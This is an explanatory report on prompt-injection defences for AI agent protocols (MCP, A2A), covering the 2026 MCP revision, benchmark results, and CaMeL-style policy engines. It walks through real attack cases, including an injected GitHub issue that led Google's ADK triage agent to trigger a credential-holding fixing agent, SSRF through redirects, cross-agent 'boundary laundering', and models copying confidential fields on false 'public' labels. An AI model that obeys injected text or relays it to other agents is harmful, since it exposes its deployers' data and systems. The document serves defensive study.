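SEP-1913 is not yet part of MCP and does not appear in the July 2026 revision. That month, a Model Context Protocol page on annotation work still listed it as a draft and had not resolved how to handle annotations on responses. An experimental repository contains Python reference code, which kapil8811 submitted for review in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*. An implementer could adopt the idea within one company now, but could not expect another company's server to supply the labels.

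### What the July 2026 revision changed

Earlier versions of MCP kept a session open between client and server, and let the server send the client unsolicited requests. The revision of 28 July removed both, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Before the release, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, researchers at the security company Akamai, wrote in *The New MCP Specification* that they expected the change to end the hijacking of protocol sessions and unsolicited prompts from servers. Their warning that building the critical security boundaries would now be entirely up to developers is only partly right.

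A server can now ask for more information only in its reply to a call. In Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the server ends the call by returning the result type "input required", its question and, optionally, a string called `requestState` that records its progress. The client obtains an answer and repeats the original call with the answer and the unchanged string.

A dishonest client could alter that string, for example to claim that someone had already approved the call. The final text therefore requires servers to treat the string as attacker-controlled. If it affects permissions, access or business logic, the server MUST protect it cryptographically and reject any altered version. The server SHOULD also tie the string to one user, one request and a short lifetime. MCP makes the cryptographic protection mandatory in these cases but, as Zavodchik and colleagues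 point out, sets no single format for it.

MCP's rules for longer-lived state are weaker. A server that stores a shopping basket, for example, returns an identifier, or handle, which the model supplies in later calls. MCP advises servers to check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the handle, but this advice is explicitly non-binding. A server that skips the check has the same weakness as an A2A agent that lets any client with a context identifier join a conversation.

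Because handles pass through the model, prompt injection can make it use the wrong one even when the server checks ownership. Suppose the purchasing company has two open orders, and text in a quote causes the model to add an item to the wrong one. The company owns both orders, so the server's check succeeds. Only comparing the call with the employee's request would reveal the mistake.

Even without unsolicited requests, a malicious server can still send a misleading one, such as asking for a password when the agent calls one of its tools, and it may repeat the question on each retry. An honest server can use the same mechanism for its own approval step. In the Model Context Protocol release announcement, Supabase's head of product, Inian Parameshwaran, describes having tools confirm with the user before they create a paid project or run a query that deletes data. This could catch a call that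 a misled model makes, but only if the question reaches a person. The specification doesn't guarantee that, because it lets the client obtain the answer from the user "or other sources".

Zavodchik and colleagues point out that an attacker might mislead a gateway by putting a permitted tool's name in the header it reads and a forbidden tool's name in the message body. The revision defines an error for mismatched headers, so a server has a standard way to refuse such a request. Zavodchik and colleagues also warn against trusting the metadata that now accompanies every request, because the client writes it and it is unsigned.

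The revision also deprecates sampling, a feature that lets a server request text from the client's model. Sampling will keep working for at least twelve months, but new products should not adopt it. None of the listed changes requires a host to check a tool call with its user.

### AttestMCP and the measured effect of MCP

In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) tried to measure how much of the risk comes from MCP's own design. They identified three weaknesses in the 2024 specification. Servers declare their own capabilities, and nobody verifies them. A server could use sampling to give the model text that appeared to come from the user, and none of the three host applications they examined marked such text. Results from all connected servers mix in one context, so text from one server can trigger calls to another.

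They ran 847 attack scenarios on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, first with tools connected by direct function calls and then through MCP. They repeated the MCP tests with AttestMCP, their proposed extension. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Direct calls | MCP | MCP with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in retrieved content | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
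| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Injection through sampling | Not applicable | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

The paper summarises the effect of MCP as a rise of 23–41%. These figures are percentage points, and the smallest rise in the table, for retrieved content, is 16.6 points, below that range. The overall rate doubled.

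It isn't clear why MCP had such a large effect on the first two attacks. Both conditions used the same tools, injected text and prompting strategy, and a model should respond in much the same way to the same words however they arrive. The test software may have presented the results differently in the two conditions. The cross-server result is easier to explain, because a malicious server has more opportunities to attack when other servers share its context. Attacks succeeded 78.3% of the time with one of five servers compromised, compared with 47.8% for a single server.

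AttestMCP adds four main protections. An authority signs a certificate that lists what a server may offer. The server authenticates each message, with a timestamp and a one-time number to prevent replay. The client labels sampling requests with the server that sent them. The user has to authorise any flow of data from one server to another. The extension added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to a message, or 2.4 once the certificate was in memory, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to answer.

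The last protection, isolation, probably matters most for prompt injection, but it reduces task completion. Without it, agents completed 94.2% of their tasks and cross-server attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time. Asking the user about each flow reduced these figures to 87.4% and 31.7%, and a complete ban reduced them to 61.8% and 8.7%. AttestMCP asks the user by default, yet its cross-server attack success rate in the main table is 8.7%, the same as for the complete ban. The paper does not explain this discrepancy, so implementers cannot assume that asking the user is as secure as a ban.

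The measurements also assume that users read those prompts carefully, and Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that the result would be weaker if users approved them out of habit. They did not test attacks designed to get around AttestMCP. A properly certified server could still return a hostile email, and attacks of this kind account for most of the remaining 12.4%. Part of the analysis is now out of date because the July revision deprecated sampling and removed the opening handshake in which servers declared their capabilities, but the revision did not add isolation between servers.

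*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes another extension to address a similar problem. MCP standardises messages but not trust, so a host has no agreed way to learn which servers it may use, how sensitive a task each server may handle, or which of their tools are off limits. The proposal grew out of work to connect an agent safely to Google's servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive.

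### The NSA's advice

The NSA guidance treats approval as one of MCP's weak points. Many products ask users to connect an account and then click "allow" for individual actions, but some cannot record these approvals as rules. Even with an approval process, a server the user has already approved can often gain new capabilities or access to new data without new approval.

Its recommendations go well beyond the protocol. It advises organisations to run each tool in a sandbox with the fewest permissions it needs, keep tools for public data separate from tools for sensitive data, and send outgoing traffic through a proxy that allows only listed destinations. It also advises them to treat every tool's output as untrusted input to the next, log each call with its exact parameters and the identities involved, and add signatures and expiry times to messages.

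These measures stop different attacks. Signatures would not have helped in the WhatsApp case, because the malicious server could have signed both of its descriptions. An outgoing proxy blocks a transfer to an unknown address, but not one that stays within an approved service. In another case from the guidance, a GitHub server with access to all of a user's repositories let malicious tools copy private material into public ones. Separate permissions for each repository would have prevented that, while a proxy that allowed GitHub would not.

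The NSA also includes scanning for disallowed keywords among its output filters, although David C warns against keyword blocklists. A keyword filter may catch careless attacks, and does little harm if nobody relies on it.

The Coalition for Secure AI's industry guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), draws a related distinction by listing failure to separate input from instructions as a different threat from ordinary failures of input validation. This paper and the NSA's guidance both predate the July revision. The coalition plans to update its paper, and imolloy's *Update MCP Security Whitepaper for 2026-07-28* lists the advice on sessions and server requests among the parts that need revising. The NSA's warning that servers can query their clients and act through them needs the same correction.

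### Should the standard impose stricter defaults?

Maloyan and Namiot want the protocol to require verified capabilities, labels of origin and isolation between servers. Huang and colleagues ask standards bodies to add security guidelines to the specification and create a certification scheme for clients. The argument for these changes is that products are uneven. The NSA concludes that MCP's security depends on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees", and users have no practical way to tell how disciplined a developer was.

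The opposing argument is that only the host has the information needed to check a call. A call to change a supplier's bank account is correct if an employee in the finance department asked for it and theft if the instruction came from a quote, but the server receives the same tool name and arguments in both cases. Schneider adds that MCP does not inherently give a server the identity of the user who started a request. The host has the employee's words, the quote and the proposed call in one place, so it can compare them. The server cannot verify that the host did so, because approved and unapproved calls are identical when they reach it.

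That is a good reason not to make human confirmation a MUST for every call. The project's March account describes developers of autonomous agents who see confirmations as a hindrance and prefer sandboxes. These developers would ignore such a rule or answer the prompts automatically, and other users would get far more prompts than they could read.

But several stricter defaults would require no knowledge of intent. A host could be required to suspend a tool when its description or schema changes, to display every argument in full whenever it asks for approval, and to record which server supplied each piece of text. It could also block data from flowing between servers until the user or an administrator allows it, though judging by the figures for AttestMCP, this would probably leave some tasks unfinished. A server cannot see whether a host does any of this, but a certification laboratory could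 test it by connecting the host to a misbehaving server and watching the result, much as Huang and colleagues tested their seven clients.

With those defaults, the purchasing agent's host would identify `update_supplier` as a tool that overwrites data and the new account number as coming from outside the company, and it would have to show the full number in the approval dialog. Someone at the company would still need to write a rule that a request for a price never justifies changing a bank account.

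## Google's triage agents and protocol pivoting: injections passed between agents

An agent with harmless tools can still do harm if its output triggers another agent with more powerful ones. Google had both kinds of agent in the public GitHub repository for its Agent Development Kit (ADK), a kit for building agents in Python. Triage agents read strangers' posts and sorted them for the project's maintainers. Other agents could review or write code, and Google intended only maintainers and trusted collaborators to start them. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how a stranger could also start them by writing to a triage agent. Lisichkin, who works at the AI security company Pillar Security, reported two versions of the attack to Google in June 2026.

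### From a stranger's issue to a maintainer's command

GitHub calls a public bug report or request an issue, and a proposed change to the code a pull request. A project can also set up workflows, which are scripts that GitHub runs when something happens, such as somebody posting a comment. One version of the attack began with an issue:

1. A stranger opens an issue that contains a prompt injection.
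2. A workflow starts a triage agent to analyse the issue, as it does for any issue from outside.
3. The triage agent follows the injected instruction and posts a comment containing the command that requests an automatic fix.
4. Another workflow sees the command and checks that a trusted account posted it. The triage agent posts as "adk-bot", a user account with collaborator status, so the check succeeds.
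5. The workflow starts the fixing agent, which reads the issue and writes code.

The check in step 4 worked as written. It identified the account that had posted the command, and the project treated that as proof that a trusted person wanted the fixing agent to run. That was reasonable when only people used collaborator accounts, but adk-bot's posts depended on whatever its model had just read.

The other version began with a pull request and a different command, which started an agent based on Gemini CLI, Google's coding assistant. Here the triage agent had tools only for reading, labelling and commenting on pull requests. Even this limited set is unsafe if another program treats comments as commands.

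Lisichkin calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system. The flaw was in a production repository, but Lisichkin tested the pull-request version in a laboratory copy. Another researcher had already used injected text to make the real triage agent on Google's repository post a harmless test marker. Pillar also logged other people's injection attempts there but reports no resulting damage.

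In the laboratory, the model ignored the injection until Lisichkin rewrote it as a routine step under the project's contribution guidelines, leaving little for a phrase filter to find.

In both versions, the agents communicated through GitHub comments and did not use A2A. The Gemini agent used an MCP server to work with GitHub, but MCP did not carry the command between the two agents. An A2A login would not have helped, because the triage agent would have logged in correctly as itself.

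### What the attacker could gain, and Google's fix

In the pull-request version, the attacker could steal a token that allowed changes to issues and pull requests but could not push code, which was enough to forge a review. The attacker would submit malicious code, wait for a collaborator to look at it, and then use a separate pull request to prompt-inject the agent. With the stolen token, the attacker could rewrite the collaborator's comment as a request for an automated check and post an approval from GitHub's automation account. The forged review would look convincing, but the attack would still depend on a maintainer merging the code.

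The issue version exposed more. The fixing agent could run only commands that began with `git` or `gh`, two standard developer tools. But `git` can start other programs, and no rule restricted the agent from writing files. An attacker could therefore run any program on the machine, which held adk-bot's long-lived token, a Google API key and a key to a Google Cloud account. It is unclear what an attacker could have done with these credentials. Lisichkin could not establish whether the token allowed changes to the main code. Google said the cloud key gave access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for AI models. It also said that code from the repository had to pass through an internal import and review step before entering Google's codebase.

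Google had removed the workflows behind the issue version by 2 July and confirmed a fix on 21 July. It also hardened the repository against the pull-request version, but did not specify the changes in its reply to Pillar. It credited the pull-request finding but paid no reward for it because the attack relied on deceiving a maintainer.

Removing a workflow gives other implementers no design to copy. Lisichkin advises giving agents their own identities with narrow permissions instead of user accounts, and letting one agent start a more powerful one only through a control that a prompt injection cannot forge. Here, the simplest such control would be to ignore commands from adk-bot.

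That would close the route through comments, but it would not solve the whole problem, because the fixing agent fetched the issue's title, text and every comment, all of which a stranger could write. A maintainer who requested a fix for a poisoned issue in good faith would have given the same hostile text to the same agent, with access to the same credentials. In May, Lisichkin (2026) had reported in *My Agentic Trust Issues* an attack that needed no second agent, in which a single public issue could lead to a full compromise of the Gemini CLI repository.

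### "Protocol pivoting" and its standing

Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, uses the term "protocol pivoting" for attacks that use influence gained through one agent protocol to act through another. The definition comes from Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, which lists the same researcher as Anas Mohiuddin Syed. It describes four steps:

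1. An injected instruction enters content that an agent with MCP tools is processing.
2. The agent calls an MCP tool against an internal service.
3. The agent delegates a task over A2A to another agent, which inherits the first agent's trust.
4. That agent negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

In the purchasing example, a hostile quote might lead the purchasing agent to read an internal price list through MCP and then ask a contracts agent, over A2A, to renegotiate with the supplier. The contracts agent would see a request from another agent in the same organisation.

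Syed's document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards. The IETF lists it as an individual document with no publication stream, so its MUST requirements are not binding. It was due to expire on 3 December 2026 unless Syed renewed it. The draft presents protocol pivoting as an area for further analysis and includes no production cases of its own.

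The draft also wrongly states that MCP has no normative security requirements, when MCP specifies that servers MUST validate inputs and control access. Its proposed ban on servers accepting tool calls before the opening handshake is out of date, because MCP has since removed the handshake. Its advice on web requests is more useful, as a later finding shows.

### Six organisations, two severity scores

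By October 2026, Syed had demonstrated attacks on systems connected with six organisations, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026). Infobae's *El nuevo peligro de la IA* (2026) gives the same two severity scores and dates the discoveries to the previous five months.

| Organisation | Severity out of 10 | Reported fix |
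|---|---|---|
| Google (MCP Toolbox for Databases) | 8 | Lists of permitted address ranges; blocks on unsafe addresses |
| Rapid7 | 2.7 | Fixed in September |
| JPMorgan Chase | None reported | None reported |
| Weaviate | None reported | None reported |
| France's interministerial digital service | None reported | None reported |
| US federal government | None reported | None reported |

In the general attack, one agent picks up a malicious instruction and passes it on as an ordinary task. The receiving agent carries it out because it came from inside the organisation, though it might have refused the same request from outside. Infobae notes that this is hard to detect, since each agent may be doing what its designers intended.

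Google's high score applies to a narrower flaw. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database that matches the reported Google flaw, describes server-side request forgery. In this attack, an outsider makes a server send requests to addresses the outsider cannot reach, such as a company's internal services. Google's toolbox cleaned the parameters it received, but its web client followed redirects without checking where they led, so a crafted parameter could send the client from a permitted address to an internal one.

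An attacker could supply that parameter directly or through a prompt injection, and exploiting the flaw required no second agent. OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) rates it 8.0 and records that an attack required no privileges or user action. The score is good evidence of a serious flaw in an MCP server, but it does not measure the danger of agents trusting each other. Syed's draft had already recommended in June that servers refuse redirects by default and check the address of each destination if they do follow them, which is the right remedy for this flaw.

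Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec objects that protocol pivoting is essentially prompt injection. He is right about the cause, since a model that never followed injected text could not pass the instruction on. The term still has some use because it draws attention to the handover between agents. A company could test its MCP server and its A2A agent separately, find that both check logins correctly, and miss that the second agent treats an outsider's instruction as a trusted request when it comes through the first. The ADK attack worked the same way without crossing between agent protocols, so the trust an instruction gains in the handover matters more than the change of protocol.

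### What passes from an MCP result into an A2A message

An agent can also leak data at such a handover without any hostile instruction. *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (Mahapatra, 2026) tests whether a label on a record changes how much of the record a model sends to another agent.

Each trial began with a local MCP tool returning an invented customer record with a name, email address, phone number, account number, internal note and login token. The model then made one decision, whether to send a message to a remote agent over A2A or stop. Its instructions forbade sending confidential, internal or sensitive content unless the user or task had explicitly authorised it. The record opened with a confidential label, the words "PUBLIC - OK TO SHARE", or neither, and the six values were the same in all three versions.

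Four models each handled ten records four times under each condition, making 480 trials. A trial counted as a leak if any of the six values appeared word for word in the outgoing message. The table shows the number of leaks out of 40.

| Model | Confidential | No label | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 5 | 37 |

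Three of the four models copied more when the records were labelled public. Claude Sonnet 5 sent a message in five of the 40 unlabelled trials and 37 of the 40 public ones, and every message it sent contained at least one of the values. GPT-5.6 Luna sent a message in at least 36 of 40 trials under every condition, but copied values only from public records. The label therefore seems to have affected whether Claude sent a message and what Luna included in its messages.

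The results provide little evidence about whether a confidential label protects data. Three models leaked nothing from unlabelled records, so a label could not have reduced their leaks, and the difference for Claude, between five leaks and one, is small. The test also missed paraphrases, and covered only one set of instructions and ten invented records.

Sharing a record marked as public may be correct, but not if the label is false. Anyone who can edit the record's text can falsify a label written there. Mahapatra did not test forged labels, but an implementer should not rely on text inside a record to determine whether the record may be shared. Code could instead read the permission from a separate field that only the record's owner can change.

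An earlier experiment in the same project tested false approvals. The remote agent returned an artifact containing a claim that someone had already approved an action and an instruction for the model to carry it out now. In the control condition, the artifact listed the approval as pending. Across 319 usable trials with the same four models, no model in either condition requested a tool call that would change anything. This doesn't show that the models resist false approvals, because the task may have given them too little reason to act, and their instructions already described approval claims in remote messages as untrusted.

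The false approval did appear to change the behaviour of one model, Claude Sonnet 5, which stopped in 95% of control trials but only 25% of trials with the false approval. In the latter, it often ran a read-only diagnostic tool instead. This is much safer than changing a record, but the information it gathered could end up in a later message. Mahapatra's test software also had a gate that ignored any approval the model reported and would have blocked every unapproved change, but no model triggered it.

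### Carrying the requester's authority across each hop

In each of these handovers, the receiving agent needs two facts it usually lacks: who originally asked for the work, and who wrote the text that shaped the request. The next agent should then get no more authority than the original requester had. In the ADK case, the stranger who opened the issue would remain the requester when the triage agent posted its comment, so the comment could not start the fixing agent, which a stranger could not start directly.

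The A2ABreak study found that A2A has no standard field for the original requester. A company can still carry this information in login tokens between its own agents. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* treats the confused deputy as a risk for MCP proxy servers. Three OAuth tools help with both problems: token exchange, audience restriction and sender-constrained tokens.

Suppose the purchasing company keeps its supplier records behind a separate records agent. An employee with read-only access to those records asks the purchasing agent to compare a quote with last year's price.

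1. **The employee logs in.** The purchasing agent receives a token that identifies the employee and is valid only at the purchasing agent.
2. **The purchasing agent exchanges the token.** It cannot use the employee's token at the records agent. It sends the token to the company's login server, proves its own identity and asks for a new token that allows it to read supplier records on the employee's behalf.
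3. **The login server limits the authority.** It checks what the employee may do and what the purchasing agent may do, and grants only what both lists allow. RFC 8693, the OAuth standard for token exchange, leaves this policy to whoever runs the server, so the company has to configure it.
4. **The login server issues the new token.** The main contents could look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
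  "sub": "employee-417",
  "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" },
  "aud": "records-agent",
  "scope": "suppliers.read",
  "exp": 1796472300,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint-of-agent-key" }
}
```

5. **The purchasing agent proves that the token is its own.** The `cnf` field ties the token to a private key that only the purchasing agent holds. With DPoP, one of OAuth's methods for this, the agent signs a short, fresh proof for each request. Someone who copies the token but not the key cannot produce the proof.
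6. **The records agent checks everything.** It verifies the login server's signature, the expiry time (`exp`) and the proof. It also checks that `aud` names the records agent and that `scope` covers the operation. It can now see that the purchasing agent is acting (`act`) for a particular employee (`sub`).

If the records agent needs a third service, it repeats the exchange. The new token still names the employee as `sub`, and the `act` field can list the records agent with the purchasing agent nested beneath it. Under RFC 8693, the earlier agents in that list are informational only, and a service must not use them to decide access. The list can help an investigator, but a company that wants to refuse any request that passed through a particular agent needs a separate rule.

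Between companies, the supplier's login server would have to trust the purchasing company's tokens, and the two companies would have to agree on what the tokens mean. The purchasing company may not want to reveal which employee is asking. It could send a pseudonym or identify only itself, which protects the employee but gives the supplier less information for deciding what to permit.

### Authority without intent

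The tokens limit what a thief or a misled agent can do. Four situations show where that protection ends:

| Situation | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the token from a log | Refused | The thief lacks the purchasing agent's private key |
| The records agent sends the token to the payments service | Refused | `aud` names the records agent |
| A quote leads the purchasing agent to request a new bank account while it works for the employee above | Refused | The employee may only read supplier records |
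| The same quote arrives while the agent works for a finance employee who has asked it to update the supplier's phone number | Allowed | The token permits changes to supplier records |

In the last case, the finance employee has the necessary authority and the token is genuine. The purchasing agent holds the right key and sends the request to the right service. The request passes every check because none compares it with what the employee wanted.

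A narrower permission that covers only contact details would protect the bank account. But the quote could still supply a false phone number, and the company might later call that number to check a change of account. The agent's DPoP proof would not expose the false number, because it covers a request's URL and HTTP method but not its contents. Signing the whole message would reveal tampering in transit, but a message from a misled agent would still carry a valid signature.

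The token also identifies only the requester, not whoever wrote the text. If a maintainer asks the ADK fixing agent to repair a bug a stranger reported, the token correctly names the maintainer, and the agent would work with the maintainer's authority while reading the stranger's instructions. The software therefore has to record the source of the text separately. It can attach the author's account name to each issue and comment as it fetches them, and send those account names with any request the model then makes.

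The model cannot reliably keep this record, because it may paraphrase a stranger's sentence or combine it with a maintainer's. The software should instead mark the whole session, as the labels proposed for MCP in SEP-1913 would, even though one stranger's comment then affects everything that follows. Limiting the agent to that stranger's permissions would prevent it from doing its job of fixing bugs that outsiders report. A workable compromise would be to let the agent write a proposed fix on a machine without credentials and have a separate program submit it for a maintainer to review.

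## CaMeL and policy engines: deciding on actions outside the model

A policy engine can limit the damage from a prompt injection even after the model has started to follow it, because the model only proposes tool calls and the engine decides which ones run. Security specialists from Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, recommend refusing every call that no rule allows, and consider this the most critical pattern in agent security, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026). They name Cedar and Open Policy Agent as existing engines that can apply such rules.

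*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares such rules with a written warning. An agent whose prompt warned it against leaking data leaked it in all five trials. The agent leaked nothing in five trials when software outside the model enforced a rule blocking outgoing email once the agent's context held both sensitive data and untrusted text. The rule still let the agent read any file. Five trials are too few to establish a rate, but the difference is large.

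That rule treats the whole context as contaminated, which is too restrictive for an agent that has to act on the price in a supplier's quote. To use the price but block a false bank account, the software has to track where each value came from.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, keeps such a record. It grew out of Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent between two models, as *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains. A privileged model reads the user's request and calls tools, but never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text and has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by name, so it can pass them on without reading them.

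The DeepMind team found a gap in this arrangement. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes cannot add a step to the plan, but can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The assistant then follows the original plan but sends the document to the attacker.

CaMeL closes the gap by tracking the data as well as protecting the plan. For example, an employee might tell the purchasing agent to get a quote for 40 pumps from supplier 112 and order them if the total is no more than €40,000.

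1. **The privileged model writes a plan.** It sees the request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```python
record = get_supplier("112")
reply = ask_agent(record.agent_url, "Please quote for 40 pumps")
total = quarantined_model("Find the total price", reply, returns=number)
if total <= 40000:
    place_order("112", "40 pumps", total, record.bank_account)
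```

2. **An interpreter runs the plan.** This is ordinary code. When a step requires understanding the quote, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which must answer in a fixed format, here a number.
3. **The interpreter labels every value.** *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a successor to CaMeL, lists two kinds of label: the sources a value came from and the readers who may see it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels, so `total` carries the supplier's agent as a source.
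4. **A policy checks each tool call.** It receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call. The software can also ask the user about a call that the policy would not allow.

If the quote contains an instruction to change the supplier's bank account, that instruction reaches only the quarantined model. This model cannot call a tool and can return only a number, so the most an attacker can do is falsify the price.

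### Benchmark results

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings (an office workspace, Slack, a bank and a travel service). The attacks arrive in the results that the agent's tools return. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so they compared its published results with GPT-4o to their own results for an undefended agent. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policy checks off and then on, which separates the effect of the fixed plan from that of the policies.

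| Tasks | Model | Defence | Completed when not attacked | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | GPT-4o | None | 83.0% | 57.7% |
| All | GPT-4o | CaMeL | 53.6% | 0% |
| Banking | GPT-5.2 | CaMeL, plan only | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| Banking | GPT-5.2 | CaMeL, plan and policies | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| Banking | MiMo-v2.5 | CaMeL, plan only | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| Banking | MiMo-v2.5 | CaMeL, plan and policies | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

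Under attack, the GPT-4o agent completed about as many tasks with CaMeL (54.5%) as without it (50.0%), so the loss occurs mainly when nobody is attacking. The size of the loss depends heavily on the model and the setup. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a completion rate of 67%, while an adapted run in *SecureClaw* (2026) completed 29 of the 97 tasks. Neither figure comes from the same conditions as the table.

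In the banking reruns, the fixed plan was the main defence. For 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a step that a plan for the user's task would never contain. The policies stopped the few remaining attacks, but they also blocked close to half of the tasks that the agent completed without them. Some of the reruns did not finish, so the counts are approximate.

The policies are still worth having. AgentDojo's attacks are fixed texts, and most of them try to start a new action. An attacker who knows that the plan can't be changed would instead try to change a value inside it, such as Bob's address, and only the policies protect those values.

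### The costs of planning ahead

Many of the failures occur because the privileged model has to write the whole plan before it sees any results. It cannot add a step when a search returns something unexpected, and it has to know the format of each result in advance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add the format of the results to every tool's description before CaMeL worked reasonably well. This only needs to be done once, but MCP servers do not have to publish an output schema, so an implementer may have to write the missing ones.

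The second model adds delay. Tallam and Miller estimated in 2025 that an agent reading ten emails this way could take more than ten seconds. They suggested using ordinary parsers for structured data and reusing plans for common requests.

Somebody also has to write and maintain a policy for each tool, and a large company may have hundreds of tools. Willison is uneasy about any design that requires users to think about security policies, and the DeepMind team warns that repeated approval requests cause fatigue. Tallam and Miller would ask for confirmation only when untrusted data affects a change, and keep the strictest checks for payments, outgoing email and other irreversible actions.

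### What CaMeL does not cover

CaMeL treats the user's request and the tool descriptions as trusted, so a poisoned MCP tool description or A2A Agent Card would reach the model that writes the plan. An implementer therefore has to review descriptions before the model sees them, or write them in-house. An employee who pastes a stranger's text into a request creates the same problem.

The design also doesn't block false statements. If a supplier falsely claims to have discontinued the cheaper pump, the quarantined model will return that claim, and the plan may take the branch that orders the more expensive one. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. The attacker can choose between paths that the plan already contains but cannot add a new one.

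A user can also ask the agent to obey a document, as in an AgentDojo task where the user asks it to read a file and follow the instructions precisely. With the policy checks off, the privileged model wrote a plan that read each instruction and called the matching tool, which gave whoever wrote the file control of the agent. Turning the checks on blocks this attack, but it also blocks the task when the file's instructions are legitimate.

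Garby and colleagues found faults in the label tracking itself. When CaMeL inserts an untrusted value into a text template, it treats the result as trusted. They also constructed a leak through a step that never runs. Suppose a line would change a variable if an account balance were low. When the balance is high, the interpreter skips the line, and the unchanged variable reveals that the balance is high, even though its label still marks it as public. The second fault requires an unusually structured plan, which an outsider cannot write. The first seems more worrying in practice, since agents fill in templates whenever they compose a message.

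### Designs that followed

Garby and colleagues built an agent called RANDORI on a small programming language whose label tracking they proved sound with machine-checked proofs. RANDORI tests its plan on simulated tools before it uses real ones, so a failed test does no harm. The plan can also mark certain untrusted data as acceptable for a particular use, but the model must decide this before it sees any outside text.

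With GPT-5.2 and its rules always on, RANDORI completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice the rate of CaMeL with policies. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make a payment using the instructions in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels cannot distinguish the true payment details from the false ones in such a case, because both have the same origin.

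SecureClaw keeps the usual loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing the last result. It completed 59 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, against 29 for CaMeL in the same comparison, but unlike CaMeL it let a few attacks through. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the fixed plan to agents that operate a screen. Planning in advance was workable there, provided the model could foresee the screen's starting state and the ways a step might fail.

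### When one protected agent calls another

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a group of agents can be open to attack even if CaMeL protects each one. They connected a coordinating agent to a database agent and a notification agent, and asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well.

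The database agent and the coordinator both handled the text as data, and their plans did not change. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the request as the user's instruction, so its privileged model read the injected sentence and planned the extra email. The researchers call this boundary laundering. They also prove that the fixed plan no longer protects the group whenever an agent can pass text from an untrusted tool into another agent's instructions.

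Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into two channels, one for instructions and one for data with its labels. The interpreter prevents the instructions from depending on any tool's output, and the receiving agent's privileged model never sees the data channel.

They tested 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. Nearly all the successes without a defence were against two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, though the researchers warn that attacks designed against it might succeed. On a separate set of industrial tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 points and less than one.

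A company could use the two channels between its own agents, such as the purchasing agent and a contracts agent. It can't rely on this method with a supplier's agent, because A2A gives the company no way to confirm that the supplier's agent keeps the data channel away from its planning model.

### Has any mainstream product adopted it?

In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar stated that no mainstream agent harness (the software that runs a model's tool calls) had adopted CaMeL or similar designs, and named Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. SC Media carried the statement in August 2026, and none of the five appears to have announced such a design since.

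That statement was already too broad for the whole field in August, because Microsoft had added a related system called FIDES to its Agent Framework, a kit for building agents, on 20 May. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that FIDES labels content as trusted or untrusted and by how confidential it is. Before each tool call, code compares the tool's rules with the strictest labels on anything the model has read. By default, FIDES also hides untrusted text from the main model and gives it to a second model without tools. FIDES shares these labels and this quarantine with CaMeL, but its main model decides each step as it goes instead of following a fixed plan.

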